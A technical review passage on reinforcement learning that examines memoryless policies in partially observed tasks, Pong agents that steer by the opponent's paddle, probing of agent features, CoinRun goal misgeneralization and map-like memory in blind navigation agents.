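A similar task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook shows how much randomising helps. A corridor has three squares that look the same, and the goal lies to the right of the third. The agent starts in square 1. The actions "left" and "right" work normally in squares 1 and 3, except that "left" in square 1 leaves the agent in place. In square 2 they are reversed, so "right" leads back to square 1 and "left" leads on to square 3.

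The only two deterministic memoryless policies are always going right and always going left, and neither finishes the task. An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever, and one that always goes left never leaves square 1.

Suppose the agent instead goes right with probability p at every step. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the expected number of steps to the goal from each square. Then

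E₁ = 1 + pE₂ + (1 − p)E₁,
E₂ = 1 + pE₁ + (1 − p)E₃,
E₃ = 1 + (1 − p)E₂.

The first equation gives E₁ = E₂ + 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives E₂ = (3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and so

E₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose root between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The expected number of steps is then 6 + 4√2, or about 11.7.

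| Chance of "right" | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.1 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 |
| 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 |
| 0 or 1 | never finishes |

An agent that counts its steps can go right, left, right and finish in three steps. The random policy takes almost four times as long, but it reaches the goal without any information about its position.

Randomising works here because a wrong move only causes a delay. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a harsher task, in which every state again looks the same but the agent has only one attempt to perform three different actions in the correct order. The best memoryless policy chooses each action with probability 1/3 and succeeds with probability 1/27, whereas an agent that remembers its last action can succeed every time.

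### When randomising helps

Both tasks require different actions in response to the same observation within one episode. If an observation can occur only once per episode, randomising cannot increase the expected return. The expected return is then an average of the returns expected from each action, weighted by the action probabilities, so it cannot exceed the expected return of the best action. The factor p(1 − p) in the corridor formula reflects the need for both actions.

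This helps explain an apparent disagreement over whether memoryless policies should be random. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues write that deterministic ones may perform poorly, while random ones are near-optimal in many domains. Van Zuijlen and Antunes doubt that random policies are generally better and look only for deterministic ones. However, their policies can respond differently to the same observation at different time steps. Each combination of time and observation occurs at most once per episode, so some deterministic policy that uses the time step is always as good as any random one. In the corridor, it would go right, left, right. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, a policy that depends on the time step is not memoryless.

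The method that van Zuijlen and Antunes introduced in December 2025 is a variant of policy iteration, a standard technique that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In a fully observed task, one can improve the actions for all time steps at once. With hidden state this can fail, because changing an early action changes which states are likely to lie behind a later observation. Van Zuijlen and Antunes therefore change one time step at a time. For each observation o at time t, they choose the action that maximizes

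Q̄ₜ(o, a) = Σₛ αₜ(s | o) Qₜ(s, a),

where Qₜ(s, a) is the reward to expect after action a in state s, and αₜ(s | o) is the probability of state s given the current observation alone. The algorithm sweeps forwards through the episode, updating the state probabilities, and then backwards, updating the expected rewards. No step lowers the return, and the process stops when no change at a single time step would raise it. The result is a local optimum and may not be the best policy overall.

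On one randomly generated problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 50 actions, the method took 0.7 seconds. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps, took 516 seconds to reach the same return. These tests show how quickly one can find a good memoryless policy, but not how much memory would have added. On that point, van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier, whose method for computing memoryless policies came within 20 per cent of the optimal value in 60 per cent of a large collection of problems. (That method uses a rolling horizon, which usually means that it replans during the task, so the result may not describe a single fixed table of responses.)

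The algorithm needs probabilities to find the policy, although the finished policy stores none. It uses a complete model of the task to calculate what each observation implies about the state. Like the open-loop action lists of Eberhard and colleagues, the finished policy does not contain the model used to design it.

### Mazes that a table can solve

The theoretical results describe worst cases. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, examined how well memoryless policies perform on existing benchmark problems.

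The usual one-step learning algorithms estimate an action's value from the value they have assigned to the next observation, which is a weakness when that observation is ambiguous. Suppose two observations both lead to the same ambiguous third one, but only the first reliably leads to a reward one step later. Singh and colleagues show that a one-step method gives both the same value. Loch and Singh addressed this with *eligibility traces*, a fading record of recent observations and actions, so that a reward raises the values of everything that recently led up to it. The agent uses this record during learning, but the resulting policy is a plain table with one action for each observation.

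The first maze has 46 starting squares, and the agent sees only the eight squares around it, which gives 30 distinct observations. The learned table takes 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position, so ambiguity adds 3 per cent. Littman had already found a 416-step policy using a slow search that is guaranteed to find the best deterministic table, so no deterministic table takes fewer steps than the learned one.

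The second problem is an office with 89 states, where the agent gets the correct observation only 70 per cent of the time. The memoryless policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77 per cent of trials, compared with 44.6 per cent for a policy that earlier researchers had computed from belief states and 58.6 per cent for a hybrid method. An optimal belief-based policy cannot do worse than a memoryless one, so this comparison shows how poor the approximations of the time were, not that memory was useless.

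In a third maze with 11 states, memory makes a large difference. The agent can only sense whether there are walls to its left and right, and it gets the same reading in three squares. One of these is next to a penalty square, so the safest response to that reading is to go north. In the upper left corner, however, going north pushes the agent into a wall until a random slip moves it sideways. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 possible tables and found that the best earns 0.024 per step. Adding the previous observation raises this to 0.1124, and adding one more observation doesn't raise it further.

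Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, and van Zuijlen and Antunes, cite these results as evidence for random memoryless policies, but the policies Loch and Singh evaluated were deterministic.

### A hidden variable that never matters

In some tasks, an agent gains nothing by tracking the hidden state. One example is a corridor of three squares in which "left" and "right" always have their normal meanings and the floor is either dry or icy with equal probability. Every step succeeds on a dry floor, but on ice each step fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is. The observation does not show whether the floor is dry or icy.

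A successful first step lowers the probability of ice from 1/2 to 1/3, and a failed one raises it to 1. An agent with memory could update this belief, but the best action is "right" whatever the belief. With or without memory, the agent needs 3 steps when the floor is dry and an average of 6 when it is icy, for an overall average of 4.5. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues mention a class of partially observed problems, called contextual MDPs, in which some memoryless policy is optimal.

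### Memoryless networks on benchmarks

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared memoryless neural networks with networks that have memory, all trained with PPO, on 15 partially observed tasks at three levels of difficulty each. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a network's score is the highest average reward it reached during training, averaged over three runs. The table gives results for the easy versions of nine tasks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network, had the best overall score of the 13 network types tested.

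| Task | Missing from the current observation | Memoryless | Memoryless with clock | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a maze | everything beyond adjacent squares | 0.961 | 0.544 | 0.959 |
| Higher or lower card | cards already dealt | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.529 |
| Battleship | results of earlier shots | −0.325 | −0.226 | −0.320 |
| Noisy pole balancing | positions of cart and pole | 0.515 | 0.537 | 0.995 |
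| Pendulum | angle | 0.448 | 0.486 | 0.913 |
| Minesweeper | earlier clicks | 0.251 | 0.403 | 0.693 |
| Slot machines | which machines have paid best | 0.377 | 0.342 | 0.619 |
| Counting | how often each value has appeared | −0.847 | −0.409 | 0.177 |
| Repeat an earlier value | the value shown some steps ago | −0.320 | −0.336 | 1.000 |

An agent cannot do the last task well without memory, because the required answer is a random value that is no longer visible. In the card game, the visible card gives most of the relevant information. If it is a two, "higher" is a good guess whatever has been dealt, and counting cards only occasionally changes the best guess.

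The maze result is more surprising, because an agent would seem to need a record of where it has been. Morad and colleagues attribute it to wall following. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps to one wall eventually reaches every part. With loops, a strict wall follower can circle forever, but the randomness in a learned policy may break the cycle.

Equal scores with and without memory do not always mean that memory is useless. On the hard version of a maze exploration task, the memoryless network scored 0.858, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored −0.206. Giving a memoryless network a clock lowered its score on the easy escape task from 0.961 to 0.544. A network can ignore its memory or a clock, so neither can make the best achievable policy worse, and these losses must come from training.

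Tao and colleagues address this problem with POBAX, the suite that includes RockSample, by requiring each task to be *memory improvable*. This means that an agent with more information about the state clearly outperforms one with less when other factors are roughly equal. If giving an agent the missing information directly does not improve its score, a higher score from a network with memory is poor evidence that memory supplied that information.

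The simplest POBAX task is a T-shaped maze. A sign visible only from the first square shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1, so a memoryless agent can average at most (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 at the junction, compared with 4 for one that remembers the sign. In POBAX's version of Battleship, each shot subtracts 1 point and sinking all four ships adds 100. The ships cover 14 squares, so a perfect game would score 86.

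Tao and colleagues trained three kinds of agent with memory 30 times each on every task. In every task, all three did better than the memoryless agent but worse than the better-informed one, even in Battleship, where memory had made almost no difference in POPGym. Tao and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to small differences in training settings and test methods.

Tao and colleagues also found cases where memory seemed to help for reasons other than recovering hidden information. On simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that couldn't observe the robot's velocities beat memoryless agents that received the full state, so the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage. The researchers chose tasks where better-informed agents outperformed worse-informed ones, so their suite can't be used to estimate how common such tasks are.

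### Acting to make the next observation useful

An agent can also reduce ambiguity through its own movements. Stefano Nolfi evolved neural controllers for a small wheeled robot in a walled arena. The robot had to find a cylinder and stay near it, but its short-range sensors often gave similar readings for cylinders and walls. The evolved robots kept turning or rocking back and forth when they were near a cylinder, while the same responses carried them away from walls.

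A simplified version shows how this works without memory. Suppose a cylinder and a wall both give the reading "front" when the robot faces them. After the robot turns slightly left, a cylinder gives "edge" because its surface curves away, while a wall gives "flank".

| Reading | Action | Next reading at a cylinder | Next reading at a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| front | turn left | edge | flank |
| edge | turn right | front | does not occur |
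| flank | drive away | does not occur | nothing |
| nothing | drive forward | front, on meeting one | front, on meeting one |

At a cylinder, the robot alternates between "front" and "edge" readings and so stays there, while at a wall it turns once and leaves. The table doesn't need to separate cylinders from walls at the "front" reading, because the same action suits both and leads to different readings.

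This behaviour also complicates the use of probes. Suppose the robot meets cylinders and walls equally often and spends 100 steps at each cylinder. It then gets the reading "front" 50 times per cylinder and once per wall, so a probe that answered "cylinder" for every "front" reading would be right 98 per cent of the time. The probe would be this accurate because the robot's behaviour produces that reading mostly at cylinders, even though the network has done nothing at that moment to distinguish them from walls. If an experimenter placed the robot equally often in front of each object, the probe's accuracy would drop to 50 per cent.

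Randall Beer's evolved agents also used movement to tell objects apart. They slid from side to side beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds using a few distance sensors. Successful agents scanned an object back and forth before moving under it or away. These agents are good evidence that movement can make a shape easier to identify. But their networks had recurrent connections that could carry information from one moment to the next, so they do not show that an agent can use movement this way without memory.

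### Memory outside the network

A network without memory may still benefit from a record of the past kept outside it. Morad and colleagues count the previous action as part of the current observation, which would tell a wall follower which direction it just came from. In POBAX's Battleship, the environment blocks shots at squares the agent has already tried, so even the memoryless agent, which has no record of its shots, never repeats one.

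Toro Icarte and colleagues build in such a record by giving the agent extra actions that write to an external memory. The agent's next observation includes what it wrote. The policy is still a table from observations to actions, but with a large enough external memory it can be as good as any policy with internal memory. In the cookie game, one external bit can record whether the force is on.

Learning to use that bit was difficult, partly because the agent could record that the force was off before it had pressed the button. The learning algorithms tested did not consistently solve the game with a freely writable bit. They did much better when the agent could only choose whether to save its current observation, which prevented false entries. Such an agent tracks hidden state, but the record is outside its network, so a probe of the network's features would find it only as part of the input.

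### When success without memory is evidence

If a memoryless agent has no outside record, its features cannot contain more information about a hidden variable than the current observation does, by the data processing inequality. In the corridor with the reversed square, every observation is the same, so the features carry no information about the agent's position. If an average of 11.7 steps counts as competent, this agent is a counterexample to the full-state claim, and no probe, however strong, could change that result.

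The task-relevant claim depends on how much the agent would have gained from memory. In the icy corridor it would have gained nothing, so its success shows only that the task did not require it to track the floor. In the corridor with the reversed square, tracking would save almost nine steps. The random policy succeeds there only if the standard for success allows that delay, and tightening the standard to three steps makes tracking necessary.

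Success without memory can refute a prediction, made in advance, that a task requires a record of the past, but as with the oscillators, it cannot refute the task-relevant claim if "relevant" means whatever the task turns out to require. In POPGym's easy escape maze, for example, the memoryless network scored 0.961 out of a possible 1, so remembering the route could have added at most 0.039, however badly the recurrent networks were trained. The near-tie in Battleship is not evidence of this kind, because both scores were low and better training later revealed a benefit from memory.

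An agent with memory may or may not track the state when the task does not require it. Koul and colleagues' recurrent Pong policy reduced to a machine without memory, while some blind navigation agents have maps in their memories. A recurrent PPO agent in the icy corridor should always go right, but it would still have a reason to remember a failed step, because PPO also trains it to predict future reward and the goal takes longer to reach on ice.

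## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The controllers in the last two sections lacked information about either the current state or the past. Several Pong agents trained against the console's built-in opponent have all the information they need on the screen, including the ball, but seem to position their paddle mainly by the opponent's paddle. They usually win by a wide margin, yet most of them lose heavily once the opponent no longer moves as it did in training. The opponent's paddle is a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the right action in training but doesn't determine which action is right.

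### Why the shortcut works

The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random player control the other paddle for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two.

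A correlation of 0.996 means that the height of the opponent's paddle explains 0.996², or about 99.2 per cent, of the variance in the ball's height. The playing field is about 156 pixels tall. If the ball is equally often at every height, the standard deviation of its height is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. Predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle then leaves a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.992), or about 4 pixels. A paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that copies the opponent's height will usually meet the ball.

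However, copying the opponent's paddle may not be enough to score. According to Delfosse and colleagues, shots that beat the opponent mostly come off the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, and an error of 4 pixels is too large to aim that precisely. An agent might use the opponent's paddle to get into position and the ball to aim.

Training on reward barely favors the ball over the opponent's paddle, because following either one leads to nearly the same moves. The ball is also only a few pixels across and flickers, which is why Delfosse and colleagues think the larger paddle may be a more reliable cue.

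### Early signs in saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time and measuring how much the agent's action scores changed:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) is the list of action scores for the original frame and I′ is the frame with a blur around pixel (i, j).

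Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95 per cent of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached and the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". After the shot, when neither player could change the outcome, the map centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions.

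That explanation is closer to the Brute's memorised sequences than to paddle-following, and the map does not show the opponent's paddle as important either. The method may also understate the ball's influence, because the blur affected only the current frame and the agent's recurrent memory could still have held the ball's position from earlier frames.

In the saliency maps that Delfosse and colleagues later made for PPO and DQN agents, by contrast, all three moving objects appeared important, as one would expect of agents that play Pong properly. But a saliency map shows only that blurring an object changes the action scores. An agent that follows the ball and one that uses it only to adjust its aim could produce similar maps.

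### A different opponent

Changing the opponent's behaviour is a more direct test. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, found the problem while building an exhibit where visitors could play Pong against a trained agent. They wrote their own version of the game and gave the opponent one of two rules. The "consistently-tracking" opponent always followed the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The "partially-tracking" opponent followed the ball only while it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random.

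Agents trained against the consistent tracker often reached the winning score of 21 after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the partial tracker, an agent of the same design never scored more than 15 points in 10,000 rounds. The successful agents then played against the partial tracker and against people, and did no better than random actions. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that these agents had been using the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position. (Delfosse and colleagues, writing three years later, call the shortcut "previously unknown".)

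The ball was an unreliable cue in this version of the game too. The network received the difference between two successive frames, so a slow ball drawn in the same place twice disappeared from its input. Neuwirth and Riley reduced this problem by skipping frames. They also tried a larger ball because they thought a more visible ball could replace the information from the paddle. With a ball 6 pixels in diameter instead of 2, the agent outperformed all their others and could compete with a human opponent.

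This fits the idea that agents learn whichever cue is easiest to use, but it is not strong evidence by itself. Neuwirth and Riley do not report scores from the games in which the agents failed, and an agent might also fail against a new opponent because the ball arrives at angles and speeds absent from its training.

### Agents whose decisions one can read

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by building agents with readable decisions, which they call SCoBots, for "successive concept bottleneck agents". A *concept bottleneck* forces a network's information through a layer of quantities that people can understand.

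A SCoBot first receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. In these experiments the list came from the console's memory, so the agent did not have to learn to detect objects. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. Finally, an action selector chooses a move. PPO trains the selector as a small neural network, and a separate algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects and relations.

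In Delfosse and colleagues' Pong example, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. It appeared to make little use of the ball, although it received the ball's coordinates directly. So the difficulty of seeing a small, flickering ball probably explains this behavior less well than it does for agents that learn from images.

To test this interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The ball looked and moved as before, so an agent that steered by the ball should still have played well. They also trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from their inputs, leaving only the ball and the agent's own paddle.

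| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Play when the opponent is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from images | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | still plays well |

A random player scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong. The three trained agents' scores are within each other's margins of error, so removing the opponent did not measurably lower the score. The shortcut was therefore unnecessary for good play and could not be detected from the score. Giving the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball also stopped it from relying on the opponent.

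For SCoBots, the decision tree, the collapse and the successful repair all suggest that the agent follows the opponent's paddle. Agents that learn from images have no tree to inspect, so the only evidence is that they fail in the same situation. Neither kind of agent is likely to be relying on memorised sequences, because the games had sticky actions.

### HackAtari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many games. The paper's tool, HackAtari, offers 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game is running. In Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value. This keeps the opponent still until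 the agent has returned the ball, which should make the opponent easier to beat.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from images: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three descendants of DQN (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN). They also tested several agents that receive objects instead of images, including SCoBots. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games with sticky actions, but some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on 32 variations (30 according to one passage in the paper) of 17 games, with 30 episodes of each variation.

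For comparison, volunteers recruited through the online platform Prolific played 15 of the games. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of volunteers. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of a random player:

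change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the scores of the player and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are those in the variation. A change of −100 per cent means that the player has become no better than random. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 with either opponent, which gives the changes in the last column.

| Player | Ordinary opponent | Opponent that freezes | Change |
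|---|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO, background removed from the image | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| Human volunteers | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Against the frozen opponent, five of the six image-based algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. They still did better than random play, and DQN's score of −15 is about what the volunteers scored in the ordinary game. The volunteers' improvement is also uncertain, since the confidence intervals for their two scores overlap widely.

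IMPALA's performance hardly dropped, so agents trained against the built-in opponent do not always depend strongly on its paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as smoother policy updates, but did not test them. Removing the background also helped PPO a great deal, although the opponent's paddle was still visible.

Pong was one of IMPALA's better results. Over the 15 games that people also played, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10, and the other image-based algorithms did even worse. One of those 10 games is Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 but counts as a drop because the random player's score rose from 63 to 90. The 63 is suspicious because an earlier study reported a random score of 23 in Bowling, so nine games may be a fairer count.

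The SCoBots, which choose their actions with decision trees, were more robust, with a performance drop of less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. The volunteers improved in 13 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar input

A drop in score does not prove that an agent relied on a shortcut. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so an agent may play badly on an unfamiliar screen whichever cue it had learned to use.

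Blüml and colleagues reply that they chose variations that simplify the game. A harder game might lower the score of even an agent that understood it, but people kept or improved their scores in most of the variations, so greater difficulty cannot explain the agents' losses. On this view, an agent that had learned what the game requires should also cope with an easier version.

The reply answers the objection about difficulty better than the one about unfamiliarity. In Boxing, for example, when HackAtari turns the player's boxer red, the image-based agents' scores fall from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1, while the volunteers do about as well as before. A network that has learned to find a white boxer may not find a red one. This dependence on colour could be called a shortcut, but it is different from steering by the wrong object.

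In Kangaroo, the drop has another cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more than rescuing the joey, so agents learn to punch monkeys. HackAtari's variation removes the monkeys, and with them that source of reward, and PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0.

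The case for a shortcut is stronger in Pong. Freezing the opponent introduces no new shapes or colours, and the ball is as visible as before. It does create a new combination, with the ball at one height and the opponent's paddle at another, but an agent that steered by the ball alone should respond as before. Large visual changes also do not always make scores collapse. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 with every brick turned red, compared with 391 in the original game.

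The agent's position, unlike its score alone, could show whether it followed the opponent's paddle or was confused by the unusual combination. If the opponent freezes at height 100 while the ball arrives at heights from 44 to 164, an agent that follows the paddle should wait near 100 every time, but a confused agent would have no particular reason to stop there.

### How a shortcut can raise a probe score

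Suppose one of an agent's features equals the height of the opponent's paddle, and no feature responds to the ball. A researcher uses four frames of ordinary play to train a linear probe to predict the ball's height from this feature. The best linear probe gives the paddle's height as its prediction. The researcher then applies the probe to frames with the same ball heights but with the opponent's paddle frozen at a height of 100.

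| Ball's height | Opponent's paddle in ordinary play (also the prediction) | Error | Frozen paddle (also the prediction) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 56 |
| 76 | 80 | 4 | 100 | 24 |
| 116 | 120 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| 164 | 160 | 4 | 100 | 64 |

The ball's heights average 100, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 8,064. In ordinary play, the probe's squared errors add up to 4 × 16 = 64, so R² is 1 − 64/8,064, or 0.992. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.996, the same value Delfosse and colleagues measured in the real game. With the frozen opponent, the squared errors add up to 8,064 and R² is zero. Training a new probe on the frozen frames would not help, because the feature has the same value in all of them.

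The probe therefore decodes the ball's height almost perfectly from an agent that does not respond to the ball. The agent gets this information indirectly, from the opponent's paddle, much as the Bowling agent's step counter can predict the position of a ball that the agent never perceives. This kind of shortcut can raise a probe's score, but the probe would score low on an agent that encoded only the distance between the two paddles.

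Checking whether the agent *uses* the decodable quantity does not expose the problem either. If a researcher raises the value of this feature, the probe's estimate of the ball's height goes up and the agent moves its paddle up. Because the feature is decodable and controls the action, it would pass Li and colleagues' test for a causal world model even if it were labeled "the ball's height". That label is wrong, but a researcher can detect the error only in frames where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

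Testing an agent by moving the ball in the console's memory can give a misleading result if the game then runs for several frames. The opponent will follow the ball to its new position and the agent will follow the opponent, so the agent will appear to respond to the ball. The experimenter has to hold the opponent's paddle in place, and should also move that paddle while leaving the ball alone.

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how hard an ordinary probe result is to interpret. It describes Pong agents trained against earlier versions of themselves, which easily beat a DQN agent that had trained for longer against the built-in opponent. Linear probes on each agent's last 512 features predicted the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side, up to 30 steps ahead. R² was 0.41 for the agent trained against the built-in opponent, and 0.55 and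 0.57 for agents from two self-play methods.

The typical errors are about 17 pixels against 14 or 15 on a board 82 pixels high, a smaller difference than one might expect from the gap in playing strength. He and colleagues compare these errors with random guessing but give no baseline for an untrained network. The result is consistent with the idea that an agent learns more about the ball by playing varied opponents. But the ordinary agent's 0.41 could come from the ball, the opponent's paddle, or both, since each indicates roughly where the ball is now.

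### CoinRun, a shortcut about the goal

In Pong, the agent learns to use one part of the state in place of another. An agent can also learn a shortcut that takes the place of its intended goal. The usual example is CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin, which is always at the far right.

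Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes touched it by accident. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5 per cent.

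The agents fail because their training levels vary too little. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of those levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original failure and found that agents could handle coins placed anywhere if the coins in training were spread over the last fifth of each level.

The PPO agent even learned different shortcuts for its two outputs, an estimate of future reward and a policy. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible, while the policy was to keep moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its estimate of future reward was highest there.

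Unlike the Pong agents, these agents kept their skill when the environment changed. They must have distinguished gaps, enemies and platforms to finish the levels, but they did not act on the one object that earned reward. Competent movement through a level is therefore good evidence that an agent distinguishes obstacles, but not that it distinguishes everything its designers care about.

### What a paddle-follower models

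In the game it trained on, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle is as good a regulator as one that follows the ball. If the opponent's paddle always matched the ball's height exactly, both rules would produce the same action in every state that occurred. They would differ only in states with zero probability, which contribute nothing to the entropy of the outcome. Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes a fixed distribution of states, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

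The match in real Pong is not exact, but the SCoBots scored 17.2 with access to the opponent and 17.5 without it, which is not a meaningful difference. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle also counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's weak sense, because the paddle is part of the state and an agent that responds to it consistently is acting as a function of the state. Freezing the opponent changes the distribution of states, and the theorem does not imply that a regulator suited to one distribution will suit another.

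The agent does not need to represent the rule that makes its strategy work. The opponent tracks the ball, and the agent reads the opponent's paddle position from the screen, much as an agent with external memory reads back a note. The agent may contain no information about why the paddle is where it is or what would happen if the opponent moved differently.

An agent that only followed the opponent's paddle would be a counterexample to the claim that a competent Pong player must respond to the ball itself. It would not be a counterexample to the task-relevant claim, because its features encode the ball's height to within about 4 pixels as long as the opponent keeps tracking the ball. When the opponent freezes, the features lose that information and the agent's play collapses, as expected if the task requires knowing where the ball is.

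## Agents from which state or dynamics can be recovered

A Pong agent can win while its features distinguish few of the states that researchers probe for. Succeeding this way is much harder in some other tasks. Researchers have decoded nearly the whole state of a puzzle from some agents' features, and a rough floor plan from other agents' memory. They have also used an agent's estimates of future reward to work out how a simulated robot arm moves.

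### A puzzle in which every tile matters

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* turns the 8-tile puzzle into a visual task. The agent sees a scrambled photograph on a three-by-three grid with one empty square and slides tiles to restore it. After each valid move that leaves the puzzle unsolved, the agent loses reward in proportion to the tiles' total distance from their correct places. Every tile therefore affects the reward, so the full-state and task-relevant claims predict nearly the same thing.

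Each training run uses a fixed pool of photographs and shows one per episode. A larger pool makes the images more varied but leaves the puzzle unchanged. After training, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the arrangement of the tiles.

| Photographs in pool | PPO, million steps to 80% success | PPO, probe accuracy | SAC, million steps to 80% success | SAC, probe accuracy |
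|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 100% |
| 5 | 7.80 | 96.4% | 0.91 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 9.73 | 87.8% | 1.65 | 93.3% |
| 20 | not within 10 | 67.0% | 4.52 | 80.7% |
| 50 | not listed | not listed | not within 10 | 55.5% |

Anand and colleagues probed Atari agents that were also trained with PPO, so PPO does not always make state hard to decode. But these results include no untrained encoder for comparison, so a high score may be weak evidence of what training added. Each square covers 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. With one photograph, a square can show only eight patches or the gap, which a linear classifier can tell apart from the pixels alone. Even 50 photographs give only 400 patches, so an exact linear solution should generally exist.

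Li and colleagues do not count a model as "learned" if an equally simple function could read it from the input. The 99.8 per cent figure shows that the PPO encoder preserved the arrangement in readable form, but not that the agent had to learn to represent it. The fall to 67 per cent is more informative because the pixels still identify the tiles, so the encoder must have made the arrangement harder to read.

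Across all agents and pool sizes, probe accuracy correlated at −0.81 with the number of steps needed to reach 80 per cent success. Much of this correlation comes from pool size, which affects both quantities. With one photograph, all 11 kinds of agent had probe accuracy above 99.5 per cent, although the slowest needed almost nine times as many steps as the fastest. The listed averages give a correlation of about −0.28 among agents trained on five photographs and −0.58 among those trained on ten.

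Training stopped once an agent had solved 100 puzzles in a row. At that point, PPO agents trained on one photograph took an average of 214 moves per puzzle. Further training reduced this to 31, compared with an optimal average of 22. Agents solved almost no puzzles made from photographs outside their training pool.

### A floor plan in the memory of a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that never observe the layout they have to navigate, whereas in the sliding puzzle the current image shows the whole arrangement. Each agent starts somewhere in a virtual copy of a real house and has to reach a point given by coordinates. It senses only its position and heading relative to the start, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and failing.

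The agents learned with a version of PPO, and their recurrent memory had no built-in map. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes. Their path efficiency, which compares the shortest route with the route taken and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 per cent. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way had a path efficiency of 46 per cent, even though it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

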